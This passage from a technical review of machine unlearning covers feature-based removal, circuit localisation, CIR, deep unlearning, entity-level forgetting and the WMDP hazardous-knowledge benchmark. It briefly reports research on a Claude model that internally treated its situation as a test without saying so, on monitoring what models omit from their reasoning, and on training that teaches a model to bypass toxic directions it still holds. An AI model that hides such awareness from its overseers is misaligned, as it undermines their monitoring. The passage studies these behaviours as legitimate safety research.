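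If this is right, an edit is less likely to damage unrelated knowledge than superposition implies, but related knowledge is much less protected. A neuron that responds to many kinds of car is still shared among them, so an edit aimed at one kind will affect the others. Knowledge adjacent to the target is by definition related to it, so we can expect the two to share parts of the model even without superposition.

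### One feature or many?

Researchers who want something more readable than neurons often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity of the first. Its encoder turns a representation h into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature q a direction v_q and adds the active ones together to rebuild the representation:

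ĥ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Training minimises ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …). The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If one feature represented "hazardous virology", a developer could try to remove that knowledge by switching the feature off.

However, the concepts an autoencoder finds in a model depend on how many features the researcher gives it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example from earlier work by Bricken and colleagues. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger one, this feature split into separate features for the digits, the letters and the ASCII characters in base64. Similarly, in *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), Kassem, Shi and colleagues found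 broad concepts such as statistics in smaller dictionaries of features, while a larger one had a feature for statistical significance.

Medicine might therefore appear as one feature or as thousands, and a developer can't infer from either count how the model divides the subject. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a split may reflect structure in the model or may only improve the autoencoder's training score. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that this kind of training can't avoid splitting hierarchies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), the features of a large autoencoder were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not the smallest units. The small autoencoders were also incomplete. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an autoencoder's size to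 suit the task.

A second effect, absorption, means that switching off a broad feature may not remove everything in its category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes this to the penalty on active features. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for medicines and another for aspirin. Both should be active on a text about aspirin, but using both incurs a larger penalty than using one, so training can leave the "medicines" feature inactive there. A developer who switched off "medicines" would then miss aspirin.

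Readable labels can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal tests can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Removing a feature is a useful check on its label, because if the feature carries the knowledge its label describes, removing it should change the model's behavior.

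### Removing knowledge through features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) got a mixed result in an early test of this kind, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge. They kept only the 172 of 1,273 questions that a small model, gemma-2b-it, answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

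One feature the researchers tested was active on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. A matching question asked what it means that captive bats have less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. They had to force the feature to about −20, far outside its normal range, before the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. The model switched to a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. If the feature alone had carried the knowledge, setting it to zero should have changed the answer.

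Changing a single feature like this had minimal side effects outside biology. But the feature was active on evolution in general, so any damage was most likely within biology, and the researchers looked for side effects only in history, geography, computer science and human aging. When they changed 10 to 50 features at once in a second model, they removed much more of the WMDP knowledge. At the same level of forgetting, this model did worse on the unrelated questions than it did after RMU, the method that scrambles the model's response to forget-set text. Its predictions of ordinary web text suffered less than they did after RMU.

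Farrell and colleagues also replaced each chosen feature's direction with a random feature's direction, but still intervened only when the chosen feature was active. This made the removal much weaker in the second model but made no difference in gemma-2b-it. The gemma-2b-it result suggests that the chosen features served only to detect biology text in that model, and that any large disturbance would then have spoiled the answer.

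In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic. They had used features to steer a similar model away from WMDP answers while keeping its performance on harmless questions. Both groups changed the model's activity while it ran but not its weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the intervention.

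*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) changed the model's weights. The method first identifies features that are active more often, and more strongly, on the forget set than on the retain set. It then fine-tunes the model to keep these features inactive on forget-set text, while keeping its representations of retain-set text close to the original. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Fluency is the quality of the model's writing on prompts in and around the target field, scored from 0 to 2.

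| Model | WMDP biology | School and college biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| After RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| After CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the entanglement claim. The model's score on the hazardous questions fell almost to the level of guessing, while its score on ordinary biology fell by less than three points. On cybersecurity, the method's advantage over RMU was smaller and less consistent.

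But the forget set consisted of research abstracts on expert-level virology, and the retain set of general biology. The features that distinguish the two sets may therefore be features of virology in general. The features that CRISP suppressed fit this reading, since they concerned things like viral pathogens and how diseases spread. School and college biology exams don't measure how much harmless virology the model lost, but the drop in fluency suggests some damage close to the target.

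But one feature the method picked out in the smaller of the two models had an automatic label related to flowers and was also active on texts about how viruses replicate. Ashuach and colleagues think either the autoencoder had mixed the two concepts or the labelling tool had described the feature badly.

### Why a narrow target is hard to find

Hazardous virology is still a broad target compared with one person or one fact. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried feature-based removal on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, treating each author as a separate target. The same generator produced the authors to forget and the authors to keep, so the questions and answers about them have the same style, vocabulary and format.

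A standard sparse autoencoder separated authors poorly. Its five most selective features for an author were, on average, only 1.9 times as active on that author's text as on other text. Subtracting such a feature therefore changes the representations of other text about half as much as it changes those of the author's text.

Zehavi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. If the concepts in a representation are uncorrelated, the reconstruction error is

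E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …,

where E is the energy of a concept (the average squared size of its contribution) and C is the fraction of that energy that the autoencoder captures. Suppose the shared background has an energy of 329 and one author has an energy of 1. Capturing an extra 1% of the background reduces the error by 3.29, which is more than the autoencoder would gain by capturing the author completely.

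The ratio of 329 comes from one layer of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers compared the strength of the top three directions in the background text with that of the top three left in the forget set after subtracting the background ones. The subtraction itself weakens the forget-set directions, but the gap was far larger than for a random split of the same data. The formula describes an incentive and does not prove that an autoencoder can never isolate an author.

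For the same reason, an autoencoder should be more likely to learn features for a whole field than for a single fact within it. Medicine accounts for much of the variation in a mixed body of text, while one use of aspirin accounts for almost none. Zehavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which feature-based tools did best on broad, well-separated concepts, though their own experiments compare methods only on targets of one size.

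They got much better features by training the autoencoder to represent differently worded texts about one author similarly, and other text differently. The activity ratio rose from 1.9 to 24.5, which would cut the side effect on other text from about half to about 4%. On three small models, removal with these features was competitive with RMU and gradient ascent. So a narrow target can have usable features, at least if the developer knows in advance what to look for and has many texts about it. Like Farrell and colleagues' method, this one filters the model's activity without erasing anything from the weights.

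### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

A developer could instead look for the model's components that carry the target knowledge and edit only those. Some researchers avoid this search by steering the knowledge into chosen parameters during training, but in an ordinary model the developer has to find it after training.

Two earlier papers questioned whether the components found this way are reliable targets for unlearning. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, tested this on WMDP biology. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 50 forget-set questions and corrupted versions of them, then estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the right answers. The blocks of neurons credited with the largest contributions made up what they call the circuit. They edited this circuit and, for comparison, a random one of the same size, until the model had forgotten the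 same amount in each case.

Their score measures how far the edit changed the role of each connection in the circuit. If s is a connection's contribution before the edit and s′ its contribution afterwards, the score is

sum of |s − s′| ÷ sum of |s|.

A score of 0 means the circuit works as before, and a score near 1 means the edit has dismantled it. Scores above 1 occur when some contributions change sign. The located circuit scored 1.143 and the random one 0.743.

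Locating the knowledge therefore helped, but the random edit still achieved about two-thirds of the effect. The score also covers only connections in the located circuit, which favors an edit confined to that circuit. The circuit is also fairly spread out, with ten blocks of neurons running from the middle of the network to the last layer. The final edit changed about 3.2% of the model's parameters, or about 250 million, and few of them are likely to be used only for hazardous biology.

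Comparing a model before and after unlearning can show what else it lost. Kassem and colleagues did this for three models from which RMU had removed WMDP knowledge. For each, they trained one dictionary of features on both versions of the model, using ordinary web text, and noted which features unlearning had weakened. More than 90% of the time, the subjects they inferred from those features matched the exam subjects in which the model had got worse. GPT-4o was far less accurate when asked to guess the affected subjects from how related they seemed to the removed material. The damage therefore follows the model's internal features more closely than an outsider's idea of which subjects are related, so a developer who chooses a retain set by intuition will probably leave out some affected subjects.

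### Removing knowledge and removing behaviour

Developers also use unlearning to reduce toxic language, which is more a way of writing than a body of knowledge. Atil and colleagues argue that reducing toxicity and removing hazardous knowledge need different training objectives, and they tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For hazardous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU, which pushes the model's representation of forget-set text towards a random direction. The same objective reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%.

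For their toxicity objective, they first trained linear probes to tell toxic from harmless text at several layers, which gives a direction v_i for each layer i. They then fine-tuned the model to reduce

the sum over layers of (h_i · v_i)²,

where h_i is the model's representation of a toxic text at layer i. The sum is zero when the representation has no component along the toxic direction at any of these layers. This reduced toxic output by 6% to 24%.

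The directions differed from layer to layer, and most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Each direction was also spread over many neurons, so even toxicity isn't located in one place in the model. But at each layer, a classifier trained on labelled examples can find a direction to suppress.

The evidence for a separate knowledge objective is less consistent. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained ability into one score, where 1 is best. Their knowledge method raised it from 0.28 to 0.43 on Mistral-7B, just above RMU's 0.40, but lowered it from 0.29 to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. The toxicity method improved the score on all four models, though only from 0.43 to 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B.

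Other findings also suggest that behaviour is easier to alter than knowledge. When developers train a model to follow instructions, the places where it stores facts stay much the same, while the directions involved in refusing requests change substantially. But altering behaviour needn't remove anything from the model. Lee and colleagues found that a common method of training on human preferences left a model's toxic directions largely in place and taught the model to bypass them.

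### Does harm have a feature of its own?

Whether a sentence is hazardous often depends on who reads it and what else that person knows, whereas a reader can usually tell from the sentence alone whether it is abusive. An account of how viruses copy themselves inside cells belongs in any biology textbook, and a vaccine developer needs it as much as someone with bad intentions would. A feature responds only to the activity that a text produces in the model, so it can separate two uses of the same knowledge only if the texts differ, for instance in their stated purpose. The reader's intentions are often not in the text.

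A model may also represent a fact by combining features that it uses for many other facts. For example, it may represent the statement that aspirin prevents blood clots with separate features for aspirin, clots and prevention. Switching off any one of them would damage many other statements. A larger autoencoder might learn one feature for the whole combination, because its training penalizes three active features more than one. But that feature would reflect the training penalty, and the model would still have all the parts. Features also describe activity in one layer at one point in a text, so a capability that takes many ordinary steps may never appear there as a single pattern.

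Models do, however, contain directions that track some kinds of harm. Toxicity has such a direction at each layer, and CRISP found features that were much more active on the hazardous set than on general biology. Farrell and colleagues also cite earlier work on RMU, which suggests that a model treated with it detects a hazardous prompt and then overwrites its own internal activity by adding a large signal. This would require the model to distinguish hazardous prompts from others.

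Recognising a hazardous text is different from storing what it says. A direction that detects hazardous prompts can help a developer make the model refuse or stop making sense. It helps much less with deleting the knowledge, because the facts behind the answers may rest on features that harmless biology also uses. The directions found so far also mostly track a topic or a tone. To refute the entanglement claim for dual-use knowledge, a researcher would have to find features that separate harmful from harmless uses within one topic, and then show that suppressing them removes only the harmful uses.

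### How complete is the map?

A developer who fully understood a model's mechanisms could find every part that supports a capability and see what else depends on it. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long worked towards this understanding by trying to break models down into interpretable components, but a complete account proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring what models leave out of their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

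Practical pressure explains part of this change. Lindsey points to recent incidents of unwanted behaviour that needed investigating, and to models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The change is therefore only weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible, but it does mean developers can't count on having one soon.

Some newer tools don't need a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and another copy to rebuild the pattern from the description. Auditors can read these descriptions, which helped reveal cases in which a Claude model represented its situation as a test internally but didn't mention this in its output. The descriptions cover what is active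 at a given moment, so they don't show a developer which weights hold a fact.

Cammarata is more hopeful about a full account, since he thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron they studied does. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For unlearning, a developer would instead need to start with a fact, find all the neurons it depends on, and then find out what else each of those neurons does.

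## Can one fact be removed without damaging its neighbours?

A developer who can't trace every neuron behind a fact could instead take an ordinary unlearning step and filter out the parts that would affect other facts. Sondej and Yang (2025) built a method on this idea in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a developer can remove a single fact without damaging related ones.

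### From Paris to Madrid

Sondej and Yang first estimated how much an edit aimed at one fact affects others. For the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", they calculated the change to the weights of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that would make "Paris" less likely. They did the same for other sentences and compared the changes by cosine similarity, which is 100% if two changes point in the same direction and 0% if they are perpendicular.

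| Sentence | Similarity to the Paris edit |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The capital of France is Paris, in German | 54% |
| The same, in Spanish | 48% |
| The same, in Russian | 16% |
| The same, in Portuguese | 4% |
| Simple chemical facts, such as what salt contains | 7% to 10% |

An edit to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France therefore largely acts on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain too. It matches the English statement of Spain's capital more closely than the German statement of France's capital, so it is both too broad and too narrow. To remove the fact about Paris in Russian or Portuguese, a developer would probably have to make the model unlearn it in those languages too.

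The 84% arises because there are many ways to make "Paris" less likely. Unlearning could weaken the model's link between France and Paris, its representation of what "capital" means, or its tendency to give an answer after the word "is". Ordinary unlearning weakens all three a little, and only the first is specific to France.

Extending the earlier linear-layer example, the change to a layer's weights at one word position is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal, which is the direction in which training pushes the layer's output. The similarity of two such changes is the similarity of their inputs times the similarity of their error signals. With invented figures of 0.95 for the similarity of the France and Spain inputs and 0.88 for that of their error signals, the changes would have a similarity of 0.95 × 0.88 ≈ 0.84. In the experiment, too, the inputs were more alike than the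 error signals. This similarity compares only the directions of the changes, so it doesn't measure how often the edited model would get Madrid wrong.

### Subtracting what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang first tried blocking changes to individual weights that also mattered for the control fact that Rome is the capital of Italy. This prevented only some of the damage to Madrid, because no control fact matches the damage exactly. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight table worked better, cutting the effect on Madrid from 33% to 5% of the effect on a reworded Paris sentence. But a single row or column can still serve both representations that are relevant to the target and ones that aren't.

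Their final method therefore works with directions. It collects the inputs and error signals that the forget set produces in the model's feed-forward layers, where much of its factual knowledge appears to sit. It then finds their mean and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most. Before calculating each change to the weights, it subtracts these common parts. For an input a, the calculation is

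a′ = a − (a · m)m,

a_pure = a′ − (a′ · p₁)p₁ − (a′ · p₂)p₂ − …,

where m is the mean scaled to length 1 and p₁, p₂ and so on are the principal components. The method treats the error signals in the same way. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the error signals, though any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

In the earlier example, the inputs for France and Spain were (0.9, 0.436, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.436), which share the first entry. Subtracting that entry leaves (0, 0.436, 0) for France, which doesn't overlap with Spain. It doesn't overlap with the third question, (0.9, 0, −0.436), either, whereas the edit that protected Spain increased the damage to that question. This way, the developer doesn't have to list the neighbours, but the weights must change about 2.3 times as much to have the same effect on France.

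This method depends on the assumption that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the target. That is reasonable when the target is a list of separate facts, but it would be wrong for a developer who wanted to remove all of medicine, because medical texts share the very knowledge the developer wants to remove. The method would remove the listed medical facts and treat the rest of the subject as knowledge to preserve.

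### Does the forgetting last?

Sondej and Yang ran their main test on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with questions from WMDP, the proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge. They used a version of the benchmark without questions that test a skill, and dropped questions that had long answers or on which the model did worse than chance. The final test set had 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences stating each answer, and the researchers put three per question in the forget set.

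The researchers stopped the unlearning once the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then checked for relearning by training the model on four-fifths of the removed facts and testing it on the other fifth.

The two rival methods were gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's representations of forget-set text away from their original values. Under the 0.1% limit, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the researchers raised the limit for both to 3%. Even so, after the further training, the new method reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the better rival in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

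These multiples sound more dramatic than they are. The multiples for reducing accuracy are large partly because the rival methods barely reduced it. A method that lowers accuracy by 15 points does thirty times better than one that lowers it by half a point. The paper also claims thirty times less disruption, but that figure mostly reflects the limits the researchers set, 0.1% and 3%.

A preliminary search on the cybersecurity questions allowed 0.5% disruption and used no retain set. After relearning, accuracy was 57% with the Circuit Breakers objective alone, 44% when the researchers added their filter, and 37% when they also used their own objective. Guessing would score 25%. The filter clearly helped, but in that search a good deal of the knowledge survived or came back.

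Sondej and Yang also looked at when the forgetting lasted. In 50 runs with variants of their method on the cybersecurity questions, they recorded the model's accuracy when its error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then carried on unlearning. Further training afterwards never raised accuracy above the recorded level, so the forgetting up to that point lasted, but it could usually reverse the forgetting that came later.

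The researchers think that beyond this point, unlearning mostly breaks general representations that harmless text also uses. Training on other texts in the same field repairs those representations, and the target facts return with them. If that's right, collateral damage and shallow removal have the same cause, and a developer can't make forgetting more durable by accepting more damage. But the researchers chose 0.1% by trial and error, as the highest limit at which the pattern held in these runs. Other models and subjects may have a different limit or none.

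The main test was also small. The researchers tested only a fifth of the facts after relearning, so the final scores came from about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity questions. A single biology question could move the score by more than four points. Some of the apparent relearning may have been good guessing, since the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose, and in only 14% of the others. Such guessing would make the method look worse than it is. But average error on Wikipedia text could hide damage to adjacent facts, just as averages hid it in the aquarium fish example.

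The forget set was also unusually clean. Each sentence contained little except the target fact, and Sondej and Yang found that this greatly reduced the damage. They say that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that the existing text collections for this purpose contain mostly harmless material. Experts would have to write better ones, which would be dangerous to publish.

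We also can't infer much about skills from this result. A filter that protects common representations still allows a fact to be removed, because the distinctive part of a fact is rare. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this approach fails for tendencies such as deception, which can involve representations that are common in ordinary text. Skills probably present the same problem, since Ruis and colleagues found that a model's arithmetic draws a little on each of many documents.

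### Facts that follow from other facts

Removing a fact without damaging its neighbours may not be enough, because someone may be able to work the fact out from what the model still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of removing the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model may still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Together, these facts make it likely but not certain that Wyatt is Camila's child, since she could be his stepmother.

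Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that Wyatt has a sister called Zoe, and that Zoe's mother is Camila. There are now three ways to recover the target:

- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Wyatt's sister is Zoe, and Zoe's mother is Camila.

To block them all, the developer has to delete four of the model's six facts: the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother, one of the two facts about Xavier and one of the two about Zoe. There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to choose them, and each removes something nobody asked to remove, such as the name of Wyatt's father.

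Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning. If K is the set of facts the model knows, U is the set removed and R is a set of rules for drawing conclusions, a target k is deeply unlearned when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω stands for the remaining facts plus everything that follows from them under the rules. A minimal set is a choice of U that achieves this and from which the developer could not spare any fact. The researchers score a method by recall, the largest share of any minimal set that it removed, and by accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model still knows.

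In the example, removing only the target gives a recall of 1/4. Also removing the facts about Wyatt's mother and father raises it to 3/4, but anyone can still work out the target through Zoe. If recall is below 1, there is still at least one way to work out the target.

To test existing methods, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They taught this material to four models and tried four unlearning methods on each. The methods could remove the target fact itself without losing other facts. But when used for deep unlearning of a single fact, they either failed to reach high recall or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The larger models did somewhat better.

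Part of the damage comes from choosing the wrong facts to delete. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to choose better ones, using relationships from the Harry Potter novels. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because both are children of Arthur and Molly. The method searches the model for chains of facts that connect the two people and discards any chain that doesn't imply the target fact. It then calculates a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every remaining chain. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete facts in which the model has less confidence.

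The table shows results for 100 targets on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The unlearning method combined training on a retain set with negative preference optimisation, which makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. "Chains broken" runs from 0, for no effect, to 1. "Neighbours" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: neighbours | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: neighbours |
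|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke nearly as many chains as removing all the supporting facts, and did far less damage. On Gemma, it protected the neighbours but left many chains intact. With plain gradient ascent on Gemma, removing all the supporting facts reduced both the neighbour score and the score on a general reasoning test to zero. With the minimum cut, the scores were 0.91 and 0.70.

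The neighbour score excludes supporting facts, including those the method deletes on purpose. The chain score is an average, but one surviving chain is enough to recover a target. Qwen had about 32 chains per target in the researchers' reference data, so several could still be usable at a score of 0.88. The score also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search missed more of the chains for the extra targets.

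Such tests also need to establish what the model knew before unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) cautions that models know some facts much better than others, especially when the facts concern obscure people. If a model barely knew a fact, its failure to state it after unlearning is weak evidence that the method worked.

Deep unlearning is a stricter goal than matching a model retrained without the sentences that state the target. If the training data never mentioned Camila's child but included the other five facts, a retrained model could still support the same inference. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable, as with the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. Removing everything about the Ross family avoids this choice, because it also removes most of the facts that imply the target. This advantage of broad targets is only partial, since facts outside a category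 can imply facts inside it, as ordinary chemistry does for toxic molecules.

### One fact or the whole person?

If facts about a person support one another, removing everything about the person might be easier than removing one fact. *FAME*, by Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), allows a direct comparison. The researchers invented 1,000 actors and directors across five languages, with 20 facts about each, and taught these facts to small Llama models. They then used the same methods to remove some people entirely in one test, and to remove only some of the facts about a person in another.

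The table gives results for the one-billion-parameter model. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely its answers match the wording of the correct ones. Even a model that was never trained on a fact scores about 30, because the answers share much of their wording.

| Model | Whole people: kept | Whole people: removed | Single facts: kept | Single facts: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
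| Retrained without the target | 86.3 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 31.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 91.1 | 63.8 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| KL minimisation | 75.2 | 38.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

KL minimisation combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. It removed everything the model knew about particular people fairly well, with some damage to its knowledge of others. When the targets were single facts, it damaged the facts meant to be kept as much as those meant to be removed. This is among the clearest evidence in the language-model literature that broader targets are easier to remove selectively.

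The advantage of removing whole people is much less clear in the model with three billion parameters. KL minimisation left a gap between kept and removed material of 8.5 points for whole people and 6.9 for single facts, and gradient ascent with a retain set left gaps of 9.9 and 9.2. Neither method brought the score on removed material close to the retrained model's in either test. The advantage may depend on the size of the model, or on how strongly each method changed it.

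Savelli and colleagues also had a complete list of what to remove, which a developer removing facts about a real person wouldn't have. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of each author using the full list of 20 questions and answers, then using 20 that the model had produced when asked about the author.

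With negative preference optimisation and a retain set, the score for thorough forgetting was 0.53 with the full list and 0.09 with the model's own list. The original model picked the right answer to 66% of questions about the author. This fell to 32% with the full list and 53% with the model's own list. Swapping in more of the true facts generally improved forgetting. A longer list also helped a little, but for most methods it damaged the model's general abilities.

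Removing everything a model knows about a person can be harder than removing a single sentence, which goes against the idea that larger targets are easier. The developer already has the sentence but has to find all the facts about the person. If they miss one, the removal is incomplete, and someone may be able to deduce other facts from it.

Removing knowledge of a real person can also damage closely related facts. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) found that editing a model separately for each fact about a person produces conflicting changes. Their method, in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, makes the edits consistent with one another. They used it to remove knowledge of 100 famous people from Llama-3-8B, one person at a time. The average score fell from 79.6 to 15.9 on questions about the person, and from 90.7 to 72.2 on closely related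 facts. MEMIT, an older editing method, removed less knowledge of the person (26.6) but did less damage to related facts (76.4). The new method also did relatively poorly on questions that referred to the person without using their name.

Unlearning damaged the neighbours more in *From Anchors to Supervision*, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from little more than a person's name. They questioned the model repeatedly to map what it associated with the person, then generated a forget set from the map. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation, the model's score on the target fell by about half, from 0.68 to 0.33, and its score on related people and things fell by about two-fifths, from 0.69 to 0.40.

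Removing a still broader target can do more damage. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain-level forgetting, which covers every text on a subject and its paraphrases, from instance-level forgetting, which covers a specific statement and its paraphrases. In the domain-level test, on the world of Harry Potter, a model retrained without the books scored 74.5 on material it should have kept, but no unlearning method tested scored above 21. In the instance-level test, on TOFU, the best method forgot thoroughly and had the highest score of any method for general usefulness, 0.65 out of 1.

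These results are weak evidence against the thesis, because the two tests used different models and different measures of usefulness. The "instances" were also all 40 facts about two invented authors, which Ma and colleagues would call two entities. When Xu and colleagues removed hazardous biology, another domain, one method lowered the model's general exam score by only about a point. The size of a target evidently doesn't by itself determine how much damage its removal causes.

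### How the facts were written

Some of the difficulty may come from the text in which the model learned a fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught three models the same 862 facts about 100 invented people in several forms, then tried to remove about 100 of the facts. The forms included a separate sentence for each fact and a short biography of each person, in which one sentence might give the person's birthplace, job and children.

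The score compares how fast the targeted and retained facts disappear as the unlearning gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means that both disappear at the same rate, and higher is better. Gradient ascent and one other common method scored between 0.45 and 0.61, mostly close to 0.5, when removing scattered facts that the models had learned from biographies. The retained facts usually disappeared about as fast as the targeted ones.

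The researchers then removed all 102 facts about 12 people instead. The score improved in all 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.13. Because the training text was the same and the number of facts was almost the same, this supports the thesis more directly than most of the other evidence. The broader target was easier to remove because its boundary matched the boundary between the biographies.

Rewriting the biographies helped even more. When each biography was just a list of sentences with one fact each, the score for removing scattered facts rose by 0.09 to 0.14. In all 12 cases where both results are available, scattered facts from these plain biographies were easier to remove than whole people from the ordinary ones, so the way the facts were written mattered more than the size of the target.

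Teaching the models three paraphrases of each fact instead of one sentence also made removal at least as easy in 44 of 48 comparisons. A developer who expected removal requests could prepare the training text accordingly, but those requests often come after release and are hard to predict. For example, one celebrity may want a model to forget their family while another is happy for it to remember.

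All of these models, like those in the TOFU and *FAME* experiments, learned the facts in a brief round of fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of people was easier to remove when it came from fine-tuning than when it came from the original training. The biographies may therefore understate the difficulty of removing a fact that appeared in thousands of the web pages a model was trained on, usually in the same sentence as other facts. But Sondej and Yang removed some of Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of biology with little measured damage, even though the model had learned it from ordinary text of that kind. Other methods may therefore work on facts learned from interwoven text, where the two simple methods in the biography experiment failed.

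## What happens when hazardous biology or cyber knowledge is the target?

Sondej and Yang took their questions from WMDP, a benchmark that many researchers use to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* in March 2024. Governments and AI companies were already testing models for such knowledge, but their tests were private and covered only a few scenarios, so outside researchers had no common way to tell whether a removal method worked.

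### What the questions stand for

People could learn about weapons from a public test of weapons knowledge, so Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels when designing the WMDP benchmark. The lowest is general science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, which a model should keep. The highest is knowledge that would directly help someone cause mass harm, which the benchmark must not contain. WMDP tests the middle level, which is expert knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, resembles it or forms a component of it. A model that lacks this middle level should also lack much of the highest level.

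Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls. The questions mostly concern offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, would make a model less useful to people who prevent harm.

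Li and colleagues infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that the model could help, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the paper tested a removal method called CUT, which changes the model's representations at one layer. For each hazardous topic, CUT compares the representation of a prompt that calls the model a novice with that of a prompt that calls it an expert. The difference gives a direction, v, that is meant to stand for ignorance of the topic. CUT then fine-tunes the model to minimise

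‖h_new(x) − (h_old(x) + c·v)‖² on forget-set text, plus α‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² on retain-set text,

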